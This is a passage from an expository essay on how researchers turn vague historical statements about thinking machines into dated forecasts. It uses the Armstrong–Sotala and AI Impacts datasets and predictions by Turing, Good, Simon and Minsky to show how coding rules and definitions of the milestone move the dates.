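# Converting vague historical statements about thinking machines into dated forecasts

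## What it means to code a prediction, and the two main datasets

Since 1950 scientists, philosophers and journalists have published guesses about when a machine will think as well as a person does. Some named a year, while others said "within a generation" or "five to 500 years". To count, average or compare these guesses over time, researchers must first turn the words into dates, which social scientists call coding. Two datasets of coded guesses have shaped most of the discussion. Stuart Armstrong of the Future of Humanity Institute and Kaj Sotala of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, called the Singularity Institute until 2013) analysed the first in 2012. AI Impacts, a research project on the arrival and effects of human-level AI, published the second, a revised version of the first, in 2015.

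One sentence from a lecture for IBM shows how much a coder has to decide. In *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, the mathematician and cryptologist I. J. Good (1959) guessed that "a really useful artificial brain" would take "20 years multiplied or divided by 1 1/2" to develop. He made the guess conditional on somebody managing it within the next 100 years, and added in brackets that he thought this "odds on", meaning better than even.

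Twenty years from 1959 is 1979. Dividing the twenty years by one and a half gives a little over 13, or 1972, and multiplying gives 30, or 1989. A hundred years from 1959 is 2059. Good's sentence therefore yields four candidate years, but the spreadsheet cell holds only one. Most readers would enter 1979, although Good gave odds only for 2059.

The compiler must also decide what Good was predicting. "Really useful" could describe something well short of a human mind, but he went on to say that a good enough machine could design a better one, after which people would no longer need to work. Muehlhauser (2016), who traced many early forecasts to their original sources for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, writes that Good "seems" to be predicting both human-level AI and an "intelligence explosion". A stricter reader might leave Good out. Good also returned to the subject in 1962, 1965 and 1970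 with different dates, so the compiler must decide whether to give him one row or four.

### The parts of a record

A *timeline prediction* is a statement that implies a date, or a limit on the date, for some form of thinking machine. A *record* is one row in a dataset of such statements. It gives the speaker, the date of the statement, its wording, and the values the coder drew from that wording. A full record of Good's sentence could look like this.

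| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Speaker | I. J. Good |
| Date said | 2 June 1959 (the date on the printed lecture) |
| Exact words | the whole sentence, from "My own guess" to "odds on" |
| Source | *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, IBM Research Lecture RC-115 |
| Milestone | "a really useful artificial brain" |
| Time phrase | "20 years multiplied or divided by 1 1/2" |
| Probability | "odds on" for the 100 years; no figure for the 20 |
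| Condition | that it happens within 100 years at all |
| Coded year | 1979 |

Only the last entry is a number that can be averaged, and it depends on the coder's choice to use Good's central guess and ignore the margin. A *coding rule* is a written instruction for making such choices consistently, and a codebook is the full list of these rules. The rules matter because reasonable ones can give different dates. For "within twenty years", a coder who uses the last year the phrase allows gets a date ten years later than one who uses the middle of the span.

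The *milestone* is the event whose date the speaker predicts. In both datasets, the intended milestone is *human-level AI*, which Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, define as a machine "capable of human-comparable cognitive performance". Speakers seldom use the term so carefully. Grace (2015), in *Update on all the AI predictions*, found that some mean a near-perfect replica of a human and others mean software that can undercut a human worker without resembling one.

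*Lead time* is the number of years from the statement to the predicted date. Good's is 20 years. In a 2007 manuscript, Armstrong predicted AI for 2207, a lead time of 200 years. Unlike predicted dates alone, lead times allow comparison between forecasts made in different years. A forecast of 1979 made in 1959 and a forecast of 2032 made in 2012 both have a lead time of 20 years.

A record without the prediction's exact words and source is hard to check. For example, Alan Turing's 1950 forecast about his own test, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in conversation, appears twice in the first few pages of Armstrong and Sotala. The opening paragraph gives it as an estimate of a "30% pass rate" by the year 2000. Later, as an example of a timeline prediction, it becomes "An AI will pass the Turing test by 2000". Someone coding from the second version would not know that the forecast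 included a percentage.

It can also be unclear who made a forecast. In 1970 the journalist Brad Darrach reported in *Life* magazine that the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky expected a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Muehlhauser documents that Minsky denied saying this. The dataset that Armstrong and Sotala used has an entry under Darrach's name.

### Why anyone wants the data

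People usually code old predictions because they must plan around AI and want to know how far to trust present-day forecasts. Muehlhauser (2015), in *What Do We Know about AI Timelines?*, asks whether "we adjust our own views today to correct for patterns" in earlier predictions. He had met the argument that the field has repeatedly over-promised, so today's dates are probably too early too. Armstrong and Sotala wanted to test two bits of folklore: that forecasters always put AI 15 to 25 years away, and that they place it just before their own deaths. Both are claims about lead times, so neither can be tested until somebody has assigned a year to every vague phrase like "within our lifetime". If the coder's rule for such phrases often produces a lead time of about 20 years, the first claim will look true regardless of what the speakers believed.

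This difficulty also arises outside AI. Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* looked for a track record among forecasts reaching ten years or more ahead, and the first obstacle it reports is that many are too imprecise to judge for accuracy. Recent AI forecasts have the same problem. When jessicata compiled a list of them for the web forum LessWrong in *2025 in AI predictions*, a commenter objected that readers were misreading one group of forecasters. According to the commenter, the group had predicted that AI would manage tasks that take a Nobel laureate hours or days, but readers took this as a promise of Nobel-level discoveries, which take years.

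### Four types of prediction

Many statements about the future of AI contain no date. Armstrong and Sotala define a prediction as anything that constrains our expectations of the future, and they sort predictions into four types.

*Timelines and outcome predictions* are claims about when AI will reach some milestone. Two examples are Turing's prediction and a 2011 claim that within a decade AIs would be replacing scientists and people in other thinking professions.

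*Scenarios* are claims about what will follow if certain conditions hold. The economist Robin Hanson argued in 1994 that a human-level AI that was cheap to run and easy to copy would cause mass unemployment. He might be right whether such an AI arrives in 2030 or in 2300.

A *plan* is a claim that a given method will work if somebody carries it out, such as scanning a human brain and simulating it on a computer. A plan can imply a date once its author adds a schedule, such as an estimate of when computers will be fast enough, but the coder then records the schedule rather than the plan itself.

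*Issues and metastatements* cover obstacles, claims of impossibility and remarks about the field as a whole, such as the physicist David Deutsch's view that AI needs a fundamentally new understanding of epistemology.

Only the first type yields years, and rewording the others doesn't change that. Armstrong and Sotala show that a philosophical argument can often be reduced to a testable claim. The philosopher J. R. Lucas held that AI is impossible because a machine could not recognise the truth of a certain self-referring sentence about itself. Armstrong and Sotala offer a weaker version, that self-reference will cause trouble for advanced AI and programmers will have to deal with it. This could be checked some day, but it still gives no date to record.

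Statistics computed from the column leave out anyone who says "never", because that answer has no year. A less sceptical person who says "in 200 years" still raises the average. A dataset of timelines therefore covers only people who think that thinking machines are possible and are willing to say roughly when they will arrive. The four types of prediction also overlap, as Armstrong and Sotala admit. Good's sentence has both a date and a condition, and it counts as a timeline only because a coder can use the date.

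### The original collection

The data came from a literature search by Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter, who found 257 predictions dating back to the 1950s. According to Armstrong's *AI timeline prediction data*, Luke Muehlhauser and the Singularity Institute commissioned and paid for the work, and Sotala analysed and categorised the results. Muehlhauser later studied the history of AI forecasts for Open Philanthropy. Armstrong and Sotala write that 95 of the 257 predictions "can be considered" timeline predictions. The other 162 were of the undated kinds.

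The 95 statements did not share a format. Some speakers gave a range of years and others a single best guess. Some were talking about superintelligent machines, some about machines slightly below the human level, and a few entries summarised the views of many experts. A handful of statements needed no conversion. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, for example, had written that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. Armstrong alone reduced each of the rest to one year, his estimate of when the speaker expected human-level AI. He followed a short set of rules, such as taking the midpoint of a range, and read extracts from the sources where the rules did not settle the year.

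Besides names and dates, the spreadsheet has eight columns that AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* describes as tracking how the speaker arrived at the prediction. The labels include "causal model", "outside view" (reasoning from a class of similar cases), "expert authority", "restatement" and, for hard cases, "unclear". Several people, including Good and Kurzweil, appear more than once.

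Armstrong seems to have known that one person's readings were a weak basis for 95 dates. He released the data in two versions, one with his years and one without, and invited others to use the second to produce their own. He asked them to set their criteria before starting and to publish their results whether or not they agreed with his. The data include his own forecast of 2207, which he counted as a non-expert prediction and says he no longer stands by.

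### The AI Impacts revision

Katja Grace and Paul Christiano took up the spreadsheet at AI Impacts. AI Impacts (2015) published an account of the new version on 20 May of that year and last updated it on 10 December 2020. The account, AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, lists what they took out:

- summary results of large surveys, which the original had entered as single predictions. A survey median and one person's public statement seemed to them too different to share a column;
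- entries that appeared to duplicate the same data from different sources;
- predictions that the same person had made within less than ten years;
- data that somebody appeared to have collected in a biased way, where they could not correct the bias;
- entries that did not seem to concern general artificial intelligence;
- possibly some others, "for other similar reasons".

They also added predictions that the original lacked and corrected small typographic errors. The result had 65 records "at last count", as they kept editing it. That is 30 fewer than the original, but they must have deleted more than 30, since some of the 65 are additions. The deleted rows are on the last sheet of the file, most with a reason given, so a reader who disagrees with a deletion can restore the row.

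Besides changing which statements count, Grace and Christiano replaced Armstrong's single year per statement with one or both of two years. The "minimum probable year" (minPY) is the earliest year from which the statement implies that AI is more likely than not to exist. The "maximum improbable year" (maxIY) is the latest year at which the statement implies that AI is less likely than not to exist. A person who says only that AI will not exist by 2080 gets a maxIY but no minPY.

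The dataset's 65 predictions are a small fraction of all published forecasts. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), a survey of machine learning researchers, cites an AI Impacts count of about 1,300 public predictions as of 2018, but that count includes surveys, which presumably account for most of it. Statements that people volunteered under their own names are much scarcer, and about 70% of those in the dataset come from three sources. Muehlhauser found that 5 were by the earliest AI scientists, all from before 1971; 18 were by a close-knit group of futurists who emerged in the 1990s; and 23 came from a single series of interviews that the transhumanist Alexander Kruel conducted in 2011 and 2012.

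He suspects that the search contributed to this. MIRI created LessWrong, the site that published most of Kruel's interviews, and one of MIRI's founders belonged to the group of futurists, so MIRI's contractors could easily find these forecasts. People with friends in machine learning might have found a rather different set. The search produced only three individual predictions of human-level AI from between 1971 and 1992, and two of them were by the roboticist Hans Moravec.

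## Deciding which machine the speaker meant

Both datasets list years for human-level AI, but few early speakers used that term or meant quite that. Some predicted when a program could pass for a person in a short conversation, and others when a machine would outthink everyone alive. Before entering a year, the coder has to decide how far the speaker's machine was from human-level AI and whether to account for the difference.

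### Turing's two forecasts

Alan Turing's forecast should be an easy case because he specified so much of it. *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) replaced the question "Can machines think?" with a party game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with two hidden players, a machine and a person, and has to work out which is which. Turing believed that in about fifty years people could program computers with a storage capacity of about a billion to play this game so well that an average interrogator would have at most a "70 per cent chance of making the right identification" after five minutes of questions.

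Turing's billion refers to bits, since he defined storage capacity as the base-two logarithm of the number of states a machine can be in. The Manchester computer of his day had about 165,000 bits, so he expected capacity to grow by a factor of roughly 6,000, to 125 megabytes. *Variations of the Turing Test in the Age of Internet and Virtual Reality* (2009) treats the memory figure as a separate prediction and judges it correct, since PCs with that much memory became common around 2000. A coder could equally treat the figure as part of the milestone, in which case a program that needs far more memory does not strictly count.

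Turing's pass mark is lower than it sounds, because an interrogator who tossed a coin would be right half the time. A perfect imitator would therefore win five games in ten, and Turing asked for three. He had used a different standard when he first replaced the question about thinking, asking whether the interrogator would go wrong as often with a machine as with a man pretending to be a woman. The philosopher Jack Copeland explains in his introduction to a reprint of Turing's paper that the machine has to match the man's score. *What Next?*, a 1999 paper on research goals for information technology, remarks that judges in the man-woman game seem to be right about 70% of the time. If so, the two standards coincide, but Turing made no such claim.

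Copeland also argues that Turing considered success in the game enough to show thinking, but not necessary for it. A machine might think and still lose because its answers were recognisably unlike a person's. So even on Turing's own terms, a thinking machine could arrive before the date forecast for winning the game.

*The Incomputable Alan Turing* (2012) calls Turing's forecast "a surprisingly limited claim", which seems fair. Later writers tend to overstate it. *What Next?* first says Turing argued that computers would be intelligent in 50 years, then quotes his sentence about five minutes and 70 per cent. Someone who coded from the paraphrase would record a forecast of human-level AI in 2000.

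Shortly after his forecast about the game, Turing predicted that by the end of the century "one will be able to speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted". This second forecast is about how educated people will talk, so it needs its own milestone. Gonçalves (2024), in *Turing's Test, a Beautiful Thought Experiment*, argues that it restates the first forecast in everyday language, and that Turing never meant the game as a practical trial. He counts four versions of the game in Turing's paper, each with a different pair of players, and points out that Turing did not say how many interrogators to use.

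Turing did write, however, that really satisfactory support for his view would require waiting until the end of the century and "then doing the experiment described". Gonçalves also discusses that line and takes it as rhetoric. He may well be right about why Turing wrote the paper. But a sentence with a year, a time limit and a pass mark is more precise than most statements a coder works with, and it would be odd to exclude it because Turing was also trying to persuade people.

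Two years later Turing predicted a much longer wait. In January 1952 he discussed thinking machines on BBC radio with the mathematician Max Newman, the philosopher Richard Braithwaite and the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson. By then he had replaced the test's lone interrogator with a jury, according to the published abstract of *Can Automatic Calculating Machines Be Said To Think?* (Turing and Braithwaite, 1952). Each jury would judge "quite a number of times", sometimes with a real man at the other end, and the machine would have to fool a "considerable proportion" of its members. In IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game*, the philosopher Diane Proudfoot reports that Turing said it would be "at least 100 years" before a machine stood any chance with, in Newman's words, "no questions barred".

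Proudfoot concludes that it is a myth that Turing expected a machine to pass his test around the beginning of this century. That goes a little too far, because Turing did expect a machine to reach a stated score by about 2000. It is less clear whether he had changed his mind by 1952 or was talking about a harder test. Like the 1952 version, the 1950 paper bars no questions, and its sample questions cover poetry, arithmetic and chess, which suggests that he had changed his mind. But the 1952 version leaves out the five-minute limit and the 70 per cent figure, which were conditions of his fifty-year forecast.

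It therefore seems better to record Turing's predictions in two rows, each with its own milestone. A coder who gives Turing only one row for "the Turing test" has to choose between 2000 and some year no earlier than 2052. HowStuffWorks' *How Alan Turing and His Test Became AI Legend* seems to blend the two predictions, since it describes Turing as confident in 1950 of a win "within 50 to 100 years". Applying the midpoint rule to that range produces 2025, a date Turing never gave.

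### What Simon and Good were dating

Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, forecast in 1960 that machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". By itself, this is about as plain a prediction of human-level AI as any from the period. But after reading the surrounding passage, Muehlhauser (2016) was unsure whether Simon meant human-level AI, because Simon went on to say which jobs people would keep.

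Simon's argument relies on comparative advantage, the economic principle that each worker or machine should do the tasks at which it has the greatest *relative* advantage. Suppose one machine can replace fifty clerks or two digger drivers. It outperforms people at both jobs, but a firm with only a few machines gets the most from them by using them for the accounts and leaving the digging to people. Simon expected people to keep their greatest relative advantage in work on rough ground, in operating some machinery, in some kinds of "nonprogrammed problem solving" and in face-to-face services.

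None of this contradicts the famous sentence. Simon begins that sentence with "Technologically" and the next one with "Economically", and people could still have jobs even if machines could do everything. The doubt about which machine he meant comes from how little he expected to change. He thought people would be "somewhat less involved" in an organisation's day-to-day work and somewhat more involved in maintaining the system that did it, which is a mild forecast for a world with machines as able as people.

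If the milestone is capability, a coder can reasonably enter 1980 for Simon. Some modern definitions require machines to do all work better *and more cheaply* than people. The surrounding passage counts against reading Simon's statement that way, so a coder using such a definition should not enter 1980.

In an earlier talk, from 1957, Simon said that machines would come to handle the same range of problems as the human mind "in a visible future", but gave no number of years. In the same talk he gave ten years for a computer to become world chess champion and to write music that critics would admire. A coder who applies those ten years to the first forecast enters 1967 for an event that Simon did not date. Some early researchers believed that great chess would take them to the core of human intelligence, according to a 1983 history that Muehlhauser quotes, but that theory about chess does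 not justify the date.

I. J. Good's machines span a wider range of ability. In 1959 he forecast a "really useful artificial brain", but he did not say whether this was also the machine that could design a better one. By 1965 he was predicting an "ultraintelligent machine", which he defined as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". If both forecasts are recorded as dates for human-level AI, the first is 1979 and the second is the end of the century. Good then seems to have pushed his forecast back by about twenty years, although some of that change may only reflect the higher standard he set for the second machine.

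A 1962 passage by Good, which Muehlhauser also quotes, suggests that he expected human-level and superhuman machines to arrive close together. Good thought the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with a baby's latent intelligence would then cost many times more, but going from there to a "baby Newton" would take only a "further small percentage increase in cost". People would educate the machine and ask it to design a more economical one. Good's date for human-level machines is therefore a fair substitute for his date for superhuman ones, and vice versa. The same substitution would not be fair for someone who expected decades between the two.

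Other speakers meant machines below or above the human level. The psychologist J. C. R. Licklider reported in 1960 that an Air Force study group thought it would be 1980 before machines alone could do "much thinking or problem solving of military significance", which falls well short of a human mind. In 1961 Marvin Minsky spoke of machines that might "surpass us in general intelligence", but in 1967 he wrote only that few "compartments of intellect" would remain beyond them. Some milestones have no obvious place on this scale. Armstrong and Sotala mention the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber's "Omega point" in 2040, and say that readers must study his paper carefully to learn what would count as one.

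### Taking the date as it stands

If a speaker predicted partial or superintelligent AI by a certain year and gave no other estimate, Armstrong recorded that year as the date for human-level AI. Armstrong and Sotala justify this by noting that the list had roughly as many predictions of subhuman AI as of superhuman AI, and "not that many of either".

The first reason relies on errors cancelling. A date for partial AI is too early for human-level AI, and a date for superintelligence is too late. Let *p* be the number of records about partial AI and *a* the average number of years by which those speakers would have put human-level AI later. Let *s* be the number of records about superintelligence and *b* the average number of years by which those speakers would have put human-level AI earlier. With *N* records in all, the average date is wrong by

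(*s* × *b* − *p* × *a*) / *N* years.

With equal numbers of each kind, this is zero only if the gaps *a* and *b* are also equal. Armstrong and Sotala do not give the counts, so suppose the 95 records include 8 of each kind. If both gaps are 20 years, the average is right. If the partial machines come 30 years before the human level and the superhuman ones 5 years after it, the average is about two years too early.

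Uneven gaps like these are quite likely, because a partial AI can fall short of human level by any amount, while a speaker who shares Good's view expects superintelligence soon after human-level AI. Still, an error of two years is small in a list where forecasts often differ by fifty. With 30 records of each kind and the same gaps, the error would grow to almost eight years, so the rule is tolerable mainly because the awkward cases are rare.

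Even when the errors cancel in the average, the individual rows stay wrong. If 8 records are 20 years too early and 8 are 20 years too late, a sixth of the list is 20 years away from where the speakers would have put human-level AI. This hardly changes the overall spread. For example, if the true dates had a standard deviation of 30 years and the errors were unrelated to them, the standard deviation would rise to about 31. The errors matter more when counting forecasts that fall 15 to 25 years after the statement, since a 20-year shift moves a row out of that band or into it.

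The rule is most misleading when comparing groups. The table uses invented numbers and a gap of 20 years on both sides. Partial and superhuman machines are equally common overall, as Armstrong's argument requires, but early speakers more often mean partial machines and later speakers more often mean superhuman ones.

| Period of statement | Records | About partial AI | About superintelligence | Average error in the coded date |
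|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1975 | 12 | 6 | 0 | 10 years too early |
| After 1990 | 60 | 0 | 6 | 2 years too late |
| Both | 72 | 6 | 6 | none |

The average for the whole list is correct, but a reader who compared the two periods would overestimate the growth in lead times by 12 years and might conclude that forecasters had become more cautious. The real lists are surely less lopsided, but an imbalance in the same direction is plausible. Early speakers often described machines that would be useful or do particular kinds of work, while the later literature includes papers such as Nick Bostrom's *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), whose title refers to superhuman machines.

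The same goes for Armstrong and Sotala's comparison of 62 expert predictions with 33 by non-experts, which they found almost identical. If journalists and amateurs prefer the more dramatic machine, the coding could hide a real difference or create a false one. The rule also affects their set of 15 failed predictions, because a prediction of a partial machine counts as a failed prediction of human-level AI once its date passes, even if the partial machine arrived on time.

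### Other ways to record the milestone

One alternative is to record the milestone in its own field, with the speaker's words and a category such as "conversation test", "any work", "human level" or "superhuman". The year stays as the speaker gave it, and readers can filter for one kind of machine. The coder still has to choose the category, so the argument about Simon remains. The groups would also be small. AI Impacts' 65 records would average about 16 in each of four categories, with almost none in any category for the sparse period from 1971 to 1992. This method doesn't produce a single headline date either. It is still the best option because it keeps both the years and the milestones, which can't be recovered from the years alone. A reader who prefers Armstrong's column can ignore the extra field.

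A simpler option is to exclude every statement that does not clearly mean human-level AI. Grace and Christiano partly did this when they removed entries that did not seem to concern general AI. Strict exclusion would make the column much easier to interpret, but it would remove Turing's 1950 forecast, Good's artificial brain and perhaps Simon's "any work" from an early period that has few records. It would also discard useful forecasts of superintelligence, since someone who expects a machine that far surpasses every human by 2000 must also expect one that equals a human by then.

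AI Impacts' minPY, or "minimum probable year", can use a date for superhuman AI without correction. Good called an ultraintelligent machine "more probable than not" within the twentieth century, which implies that human-level AI is also more likely than not to exist by the end of the century. A date for partial AI has no such implication, so minPY should stay blank for those speakers. This is logical, but it makes the average too late. The superhuman dates are still somewhat later than the speakers' dates for human-level AI would have been, and the early partial dates no longer offset them.

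The remaining option is to adjust every date by a fixed gap, for instance by subtracting ten years from each forecast of superintelligence and adding twenty to each forecast of partial AI. This keeps all the records in one column, where they nominally refer to one machine. But Good's remarks suggest a short gap on the superhuman side, and another speaker might have wanted thirty years. Using a single figure replaces the speakers' views about the pace of progress with the coder's, so the dataset is no longer much use for learning what the speakers thought.

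### How far a definition can move the date

A coder who needs a defensible gap between two kinds of machine might use surveys, because researchers control the definitions. In the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI, AI Impacts asked AI researchers about two milestones that sound nearly the same. *High-level machine intelligence* arrives when machines, without human help, can do every task better and at lower cost than people. *Full automation of labour* arrives when, for any occupation, people could build machines that do it better and more cheaply than human workers.

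*How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) gives the combined forecasts from the survey's own calculations. Each date is the year by which the milestone has the stated probability of being reached.

| Milestone | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-level machine intelligence | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Full automation of labour | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |

The survey's even-odds dates for high-level machine intelligence and full automation of labour are 63 years apart, or 69 using its published figure of 2116 for full automation. The raw answers also differ widely. Respondents who gave years for stated probabilities put an even chance of high-level machine intelligence 20 years away and of full automation 70 years away, at the median. Others gave probabilities for stated years, and their median answers for 20 years ahead were 30% for high-level machine intelligence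 and 2% for full automation.

This gap is strange because an occupation consists of tasks. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply, they should be able to do every occupation, so the second milestone, read literally, should arrive no later than the first. The gap therefore cannot simply measure how long the respondents expected to wait between two machines. Much of it must come from the wording, perhaps because respondents thought of different things when they read "every task" and "any occupation".

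So the survey cannot supply the fixed gap. A coder who used it to convert a forecast about tasks into one about occupations would add more than sixty years, when the definitions justify adding none. The survey does show that older statements need caution, because its respondents had written definitions in front of them and still gave dates decades apart for nearly the same event. Simon and Good chose their own words, and "a really useful artificial brain" and "any work that a man can do" differ a good deal more than the survey's two definitions do.

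Adamczewski combines the two milestones into one estimate, which, together with his other changes to the method, puts the even-odds date at 2073. He combines them because people who report the survey tend to pick one milestone, and he finds that they have reported high-level machine intelligence far more often. A single estimate makes that harder, though he is only moderately confident that it is an improvement. But the combined estimate doesn't answer either of the survey's questions, and anyone who adds "AI researchers, 2023" to a dataset of predictions still has to choose between 2047, 2073 and 2110.

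### Scoring Turing's forecast today

Whether the event in Turing's 1950 forecast has happened now depends on the choice of milestone. One option is to record the five-minute game. *Variations of the Turing Test in the Age of Internet and Virtual Reality* reports that the record as of 2009 belonged to a program called Elbot, which had convinced 3 out of 12 interrogators (25%) that it was human. One more would have taken it past Turing's 30%. In 2025, according to HowStuffWorks, researchers at UC San Diego published a study claiming that GPT-4.5, a language model from OpenAI, had effectively passed the Turing test. Under this option, a coder who accepts the claim can mark the forecast as met 25 years late.

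There are grounds for leaving the row open. GPT-4.5 certainly needs far more than a billion bits, which matters if the memory figure is part of the milestone. Gonçalves raises a more basic objection, based on a lecture of about 1951 in which Turing said that arranging a machine's experiences so that it developed into a form its makers had planned would be "a gross form of cheating". Gonçalves infers that a machine prepared specially for the game is not a valid player, and that nobody has ever seen a practical Turing test. Few coders would accept this objection, since the fifty-year sentence contains no such condition, but those who do must leave the row open.

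If the row records human-level AI instead, as in a dataset with a single milestone, the same words lead to a different entry. Turing's date of 2000 has passed, but people still dispute whether any existing system has reached human level, so there is no agreed year of arrival to compare with his date.

Turing's 1952 forecast can be proved wrong before 2052 if a machine succeeds sooner. If the 2025 result also shows that a machine stands a chance with no questions barred, his "at least 100 years" was too long by 27 years or more. Turing would then be 25 years too optimistic in one row and at least 27 years too pessimistic in the other, based on the same experiment.

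## Turning "within a generation" and similar phrases into years

After deciding which machine a speaker meant, a coder still has to assign the forecast a year. Good gave one when he wrote "within the twentieth century", but many early forecasters gave only a length of time, such as "twenty years" or "a generation", and a few gave neither. Even a plain number of years can lead to dates decades apart, depending on how the coder reads the preposition before it.

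### Points, deadlines and spans

A speaker who says "in about twenty years" expects the machine around then. "Within twenty years" can set a deadline, meaning that the speaker expects the machine by then but doesn't say how much earlier it might arrive. It can also describe a span, with the machine as likely to arrive in the third year as in the nineteenth.

For a statement made in year *s* with a horizon of *h* years, the deadline rule gives *s* + *h* and suits points and deadlines. The midpoint rule gives *s* + *h*/2, rounded down, and suits spans. The two dates differ by half the horizon, rounded up, which is three years for "within five years" and fifty for "within a hundred years".

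Herbert Simon's "within twenty years", said in 1960, becomes 1980 by the deadline rule and 1970 by the midpoint rule. The public list *Timeline of AI timelines* gives 1985, which is the deadline rule's result if the start year is 1965. Changing the start year therefore moves the date by five years, less than the ten-year difference between the two rules.

Prepositions don't reliably show whether a forecast gives a date or a deadline. "In twenty years" can also mean "in no more than twenty years", as when a builder promises to finish a house in six months. When Brad Darrach asked AI researchers in 1970 about the forecast he attributed to Minsky, he reported that a common reply was "give us 15 years". That might be a point estimate, a deadline or a plea for patience, and a coder could defend either 1985 or 1977.

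Armstrong was trying to estimate each speaker's median date, meaning the year by which the speaker would give even odds of human-level AI. The midpoint rule finds that year exactly if the speaker is certain that AI will arrive within the period and thinks every year equally likely. Suppose instead that the speaker gives a probability *p* of arrival by the deadline, still spread evenly over the years. As long as *p* is at least one half, the even-odds year is

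*s* + *h* × 0.5 / *p*.

The forecast year for Simon's sentence depends on how likely he thought it was that the deadline would be met. Certainty gives 1970, a probability of 90% gives 1971, 70% gives 1974 and 50% gives 1980. The midpoint rule therefore fits a speaker who is certain of the deadline, and the deadline rule fits one who gives it a 50% chance.

People who say "within twenty years" usually sound sure, which favours the midpoint. But the midpoint rule also assumes that arrival is equally likely in each year, and few people in 1960 can have thought a machine able to do any human work as likely to appear in 1961 as in 1979. If the chance of arrival in a given year grows in proportion to the time elapsed, the median for a speaker who is certain of the deadline is *h*/√2 years, or about 14 years when *h* is 20. That puts Simon's median in 1974, between the dates the two rules give.

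### Minsky's generation

In *Computation*, Minsky (1967) described machines that could play games, learn to play them, handle abstract mathematical problems and deal with expressions in ordinary language. He called these the beginnings of a technological revolution. He was convinced that within a generation "the problem of creating 'artificial intelligence' will be substantially solved" and "few compartments of intellect" would remain outside the machine's realm.

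To convert "within a generation" into a year, a coder has to decide how long a generation is. Geneticists need the same figure to convert generations of descent into years, and they do not agree on it. *X-Linked MTMR8 Diversity and Evolutionary History of Sub-Saharan Populations* cites estimates for present-day hunter-gatherers of about 32 years for men and 26 for women. Because women carry two copies of the X chromosome and men carry one, these average about 28 years for that chromosome, but the paper uses 25 years in its own calculations. *Estimating the human mutation rate from autozygous segments reveals population differences* cites a long-term estimate of 26 to 30 years.

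The length of a generation also depends on the period and the parent. *Linkage Disequilibrium Decay and Past Population History in the Human Genome* assumes 25 years for the period from 1400 to 1900 but 30 for the twentieth century, when Minsky was writing. *Generation Length*, a review of how biologists use the term, reports that human generations are 32% longer for fathers than for mothers, so 25 years for mothers would correspond to 33 for fathers.

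| Length of a generation | Deadline rule | Midpoint rule |
|---|---|---|
| 25 years | 1992 | 1979 |
| 28 years | 1995 | 1981 |
| 30 years | 1997 | 1982 |
| 33 years | 2000 | 1983 |

The assumed length of a generation changes the date by at most eight years, while the rule for interpreting "within" changes it by 13 to 17. A coder with limited time should therefore give more attention to the rule. Minsky was presumably using an everyday expression, not a figure from population genetics, so either 25 or 30 years is adequate if the coder records which one was used.

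The rest of the sentence supports the deadline rule. Minsky described the end of the period, when few compartments would remain and the problem would be substantially solved. He seems to have expected machines to take over one kind of thinking after another, and the phrase dates the end of that process. Coding the forecast as 1982 would put that end halfway through the period.

The *minsky-1967* entry in AGIRecord, an online list of predictions about artificial general intelligence, converts "within a generation" to 1997. It at least gives a rule for this, that a generation is "commonly read as thirty years". But it omits the part of the quotation about compartments of intellect, which is the best evidence for counting to the end of the period.

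In computing, "generation" can also mean a generation of machines, which can be much shorter than a human one. Muehlhauser quotes the mathematician Claude Shannon using the word this way in 1961, when he spoke of computers as people pictured them "in the next or later generations". Minsky wrote simply "a generation", so the human sense is the natural reading, but a coder who finds "two generations from now" in an engineering paper should check which sense applies.

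### Whose lifetime?

Minsky had used a different measure six years earlier, in 1961, when he was 33. He wrote that "within our lifetime machines may surpass us in general intelligence", and added that he believed Simon and his colleagues shared this view.

To test whether forecasters put AI just before their own deaths, Sotala assumed that people live to 80. Minsky, born in August 1927, turned 80 in 2007. The deadline rule therefore gives 2007, a lead time of 46 years, and the midpoint rule gives 1984.

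Minsky lived until 2016, but he couldn't have known that when he spoke. An assumed lifespan is therefore a better basis for the record, even though it was wrong by almost nine years in his case.

"Our" is a bigger problem, because it may not refer only to Minsky. His mention of Simon suggests that he meant the researchers then at work, who were of different ages. He might also have meant to include his readers, or everyone alive. The table uses 80 as the age at death, except where it uses the date of Minsky's actual death.

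| Whose lifetime | Deadline rule | Midpoint rule |
|---|---|---|
| Simon, born in 1916 | 1996 | 1978 |
| Minsky | 2007 | 1984 |
| Minsky, using his actual death | 2016 | 1988 |
| A student aged 20 in 1961 | 2021 | 1991 |
| A baby born in 1961 | 2041 | 2001 |

The speaker's own lifetime seems the best default, because the speaker is the only person "our" certainly includes, and a coder can usually find the speaker's age. People at the time also heard such claims this way. In a panel discussion in 1961, Minsky offered to bet that a computer of the day could eventually read print faster than a person. John Pierce, the executive director of research at Bell Labs, liked the bet but wanted to know how long it would take to settle, asking, "Will I live so long?"

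Neither rule works well for "may". Minsky said that machines might surpass people by the end of his life, and he could have said this while thinking that they probably would not. Entering either 2007 or 1984 as the date makes his forecast firmer than it was, and 1984 does so by much more.

Lifetime phrases also bias tests of whether forecasters put AI just before their own deaths. If the coder assumes death at 80 to turn "our lifetime" into a year, and the analyst uses the same assumption to estimate the speaker's death, the two dates will always match. Minsky's record then looks like strong evidence for the pattern, although he never said that machines would surpass people *near the end* of his life. Analysts should leave such records out or count them separately.

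How much Minsky's forecast changed between 1961 and 1967 also depends on the rule. With the deadline rule, his date moves from 2007 to 1992 or 1997, depending on whether a generation is 25 or 30 years. With the midpoint rule, it moves only from 1984 to 1979 or 1982. He may have become more optimistic, or he may just have used a different phrase.

### This century and the visible future

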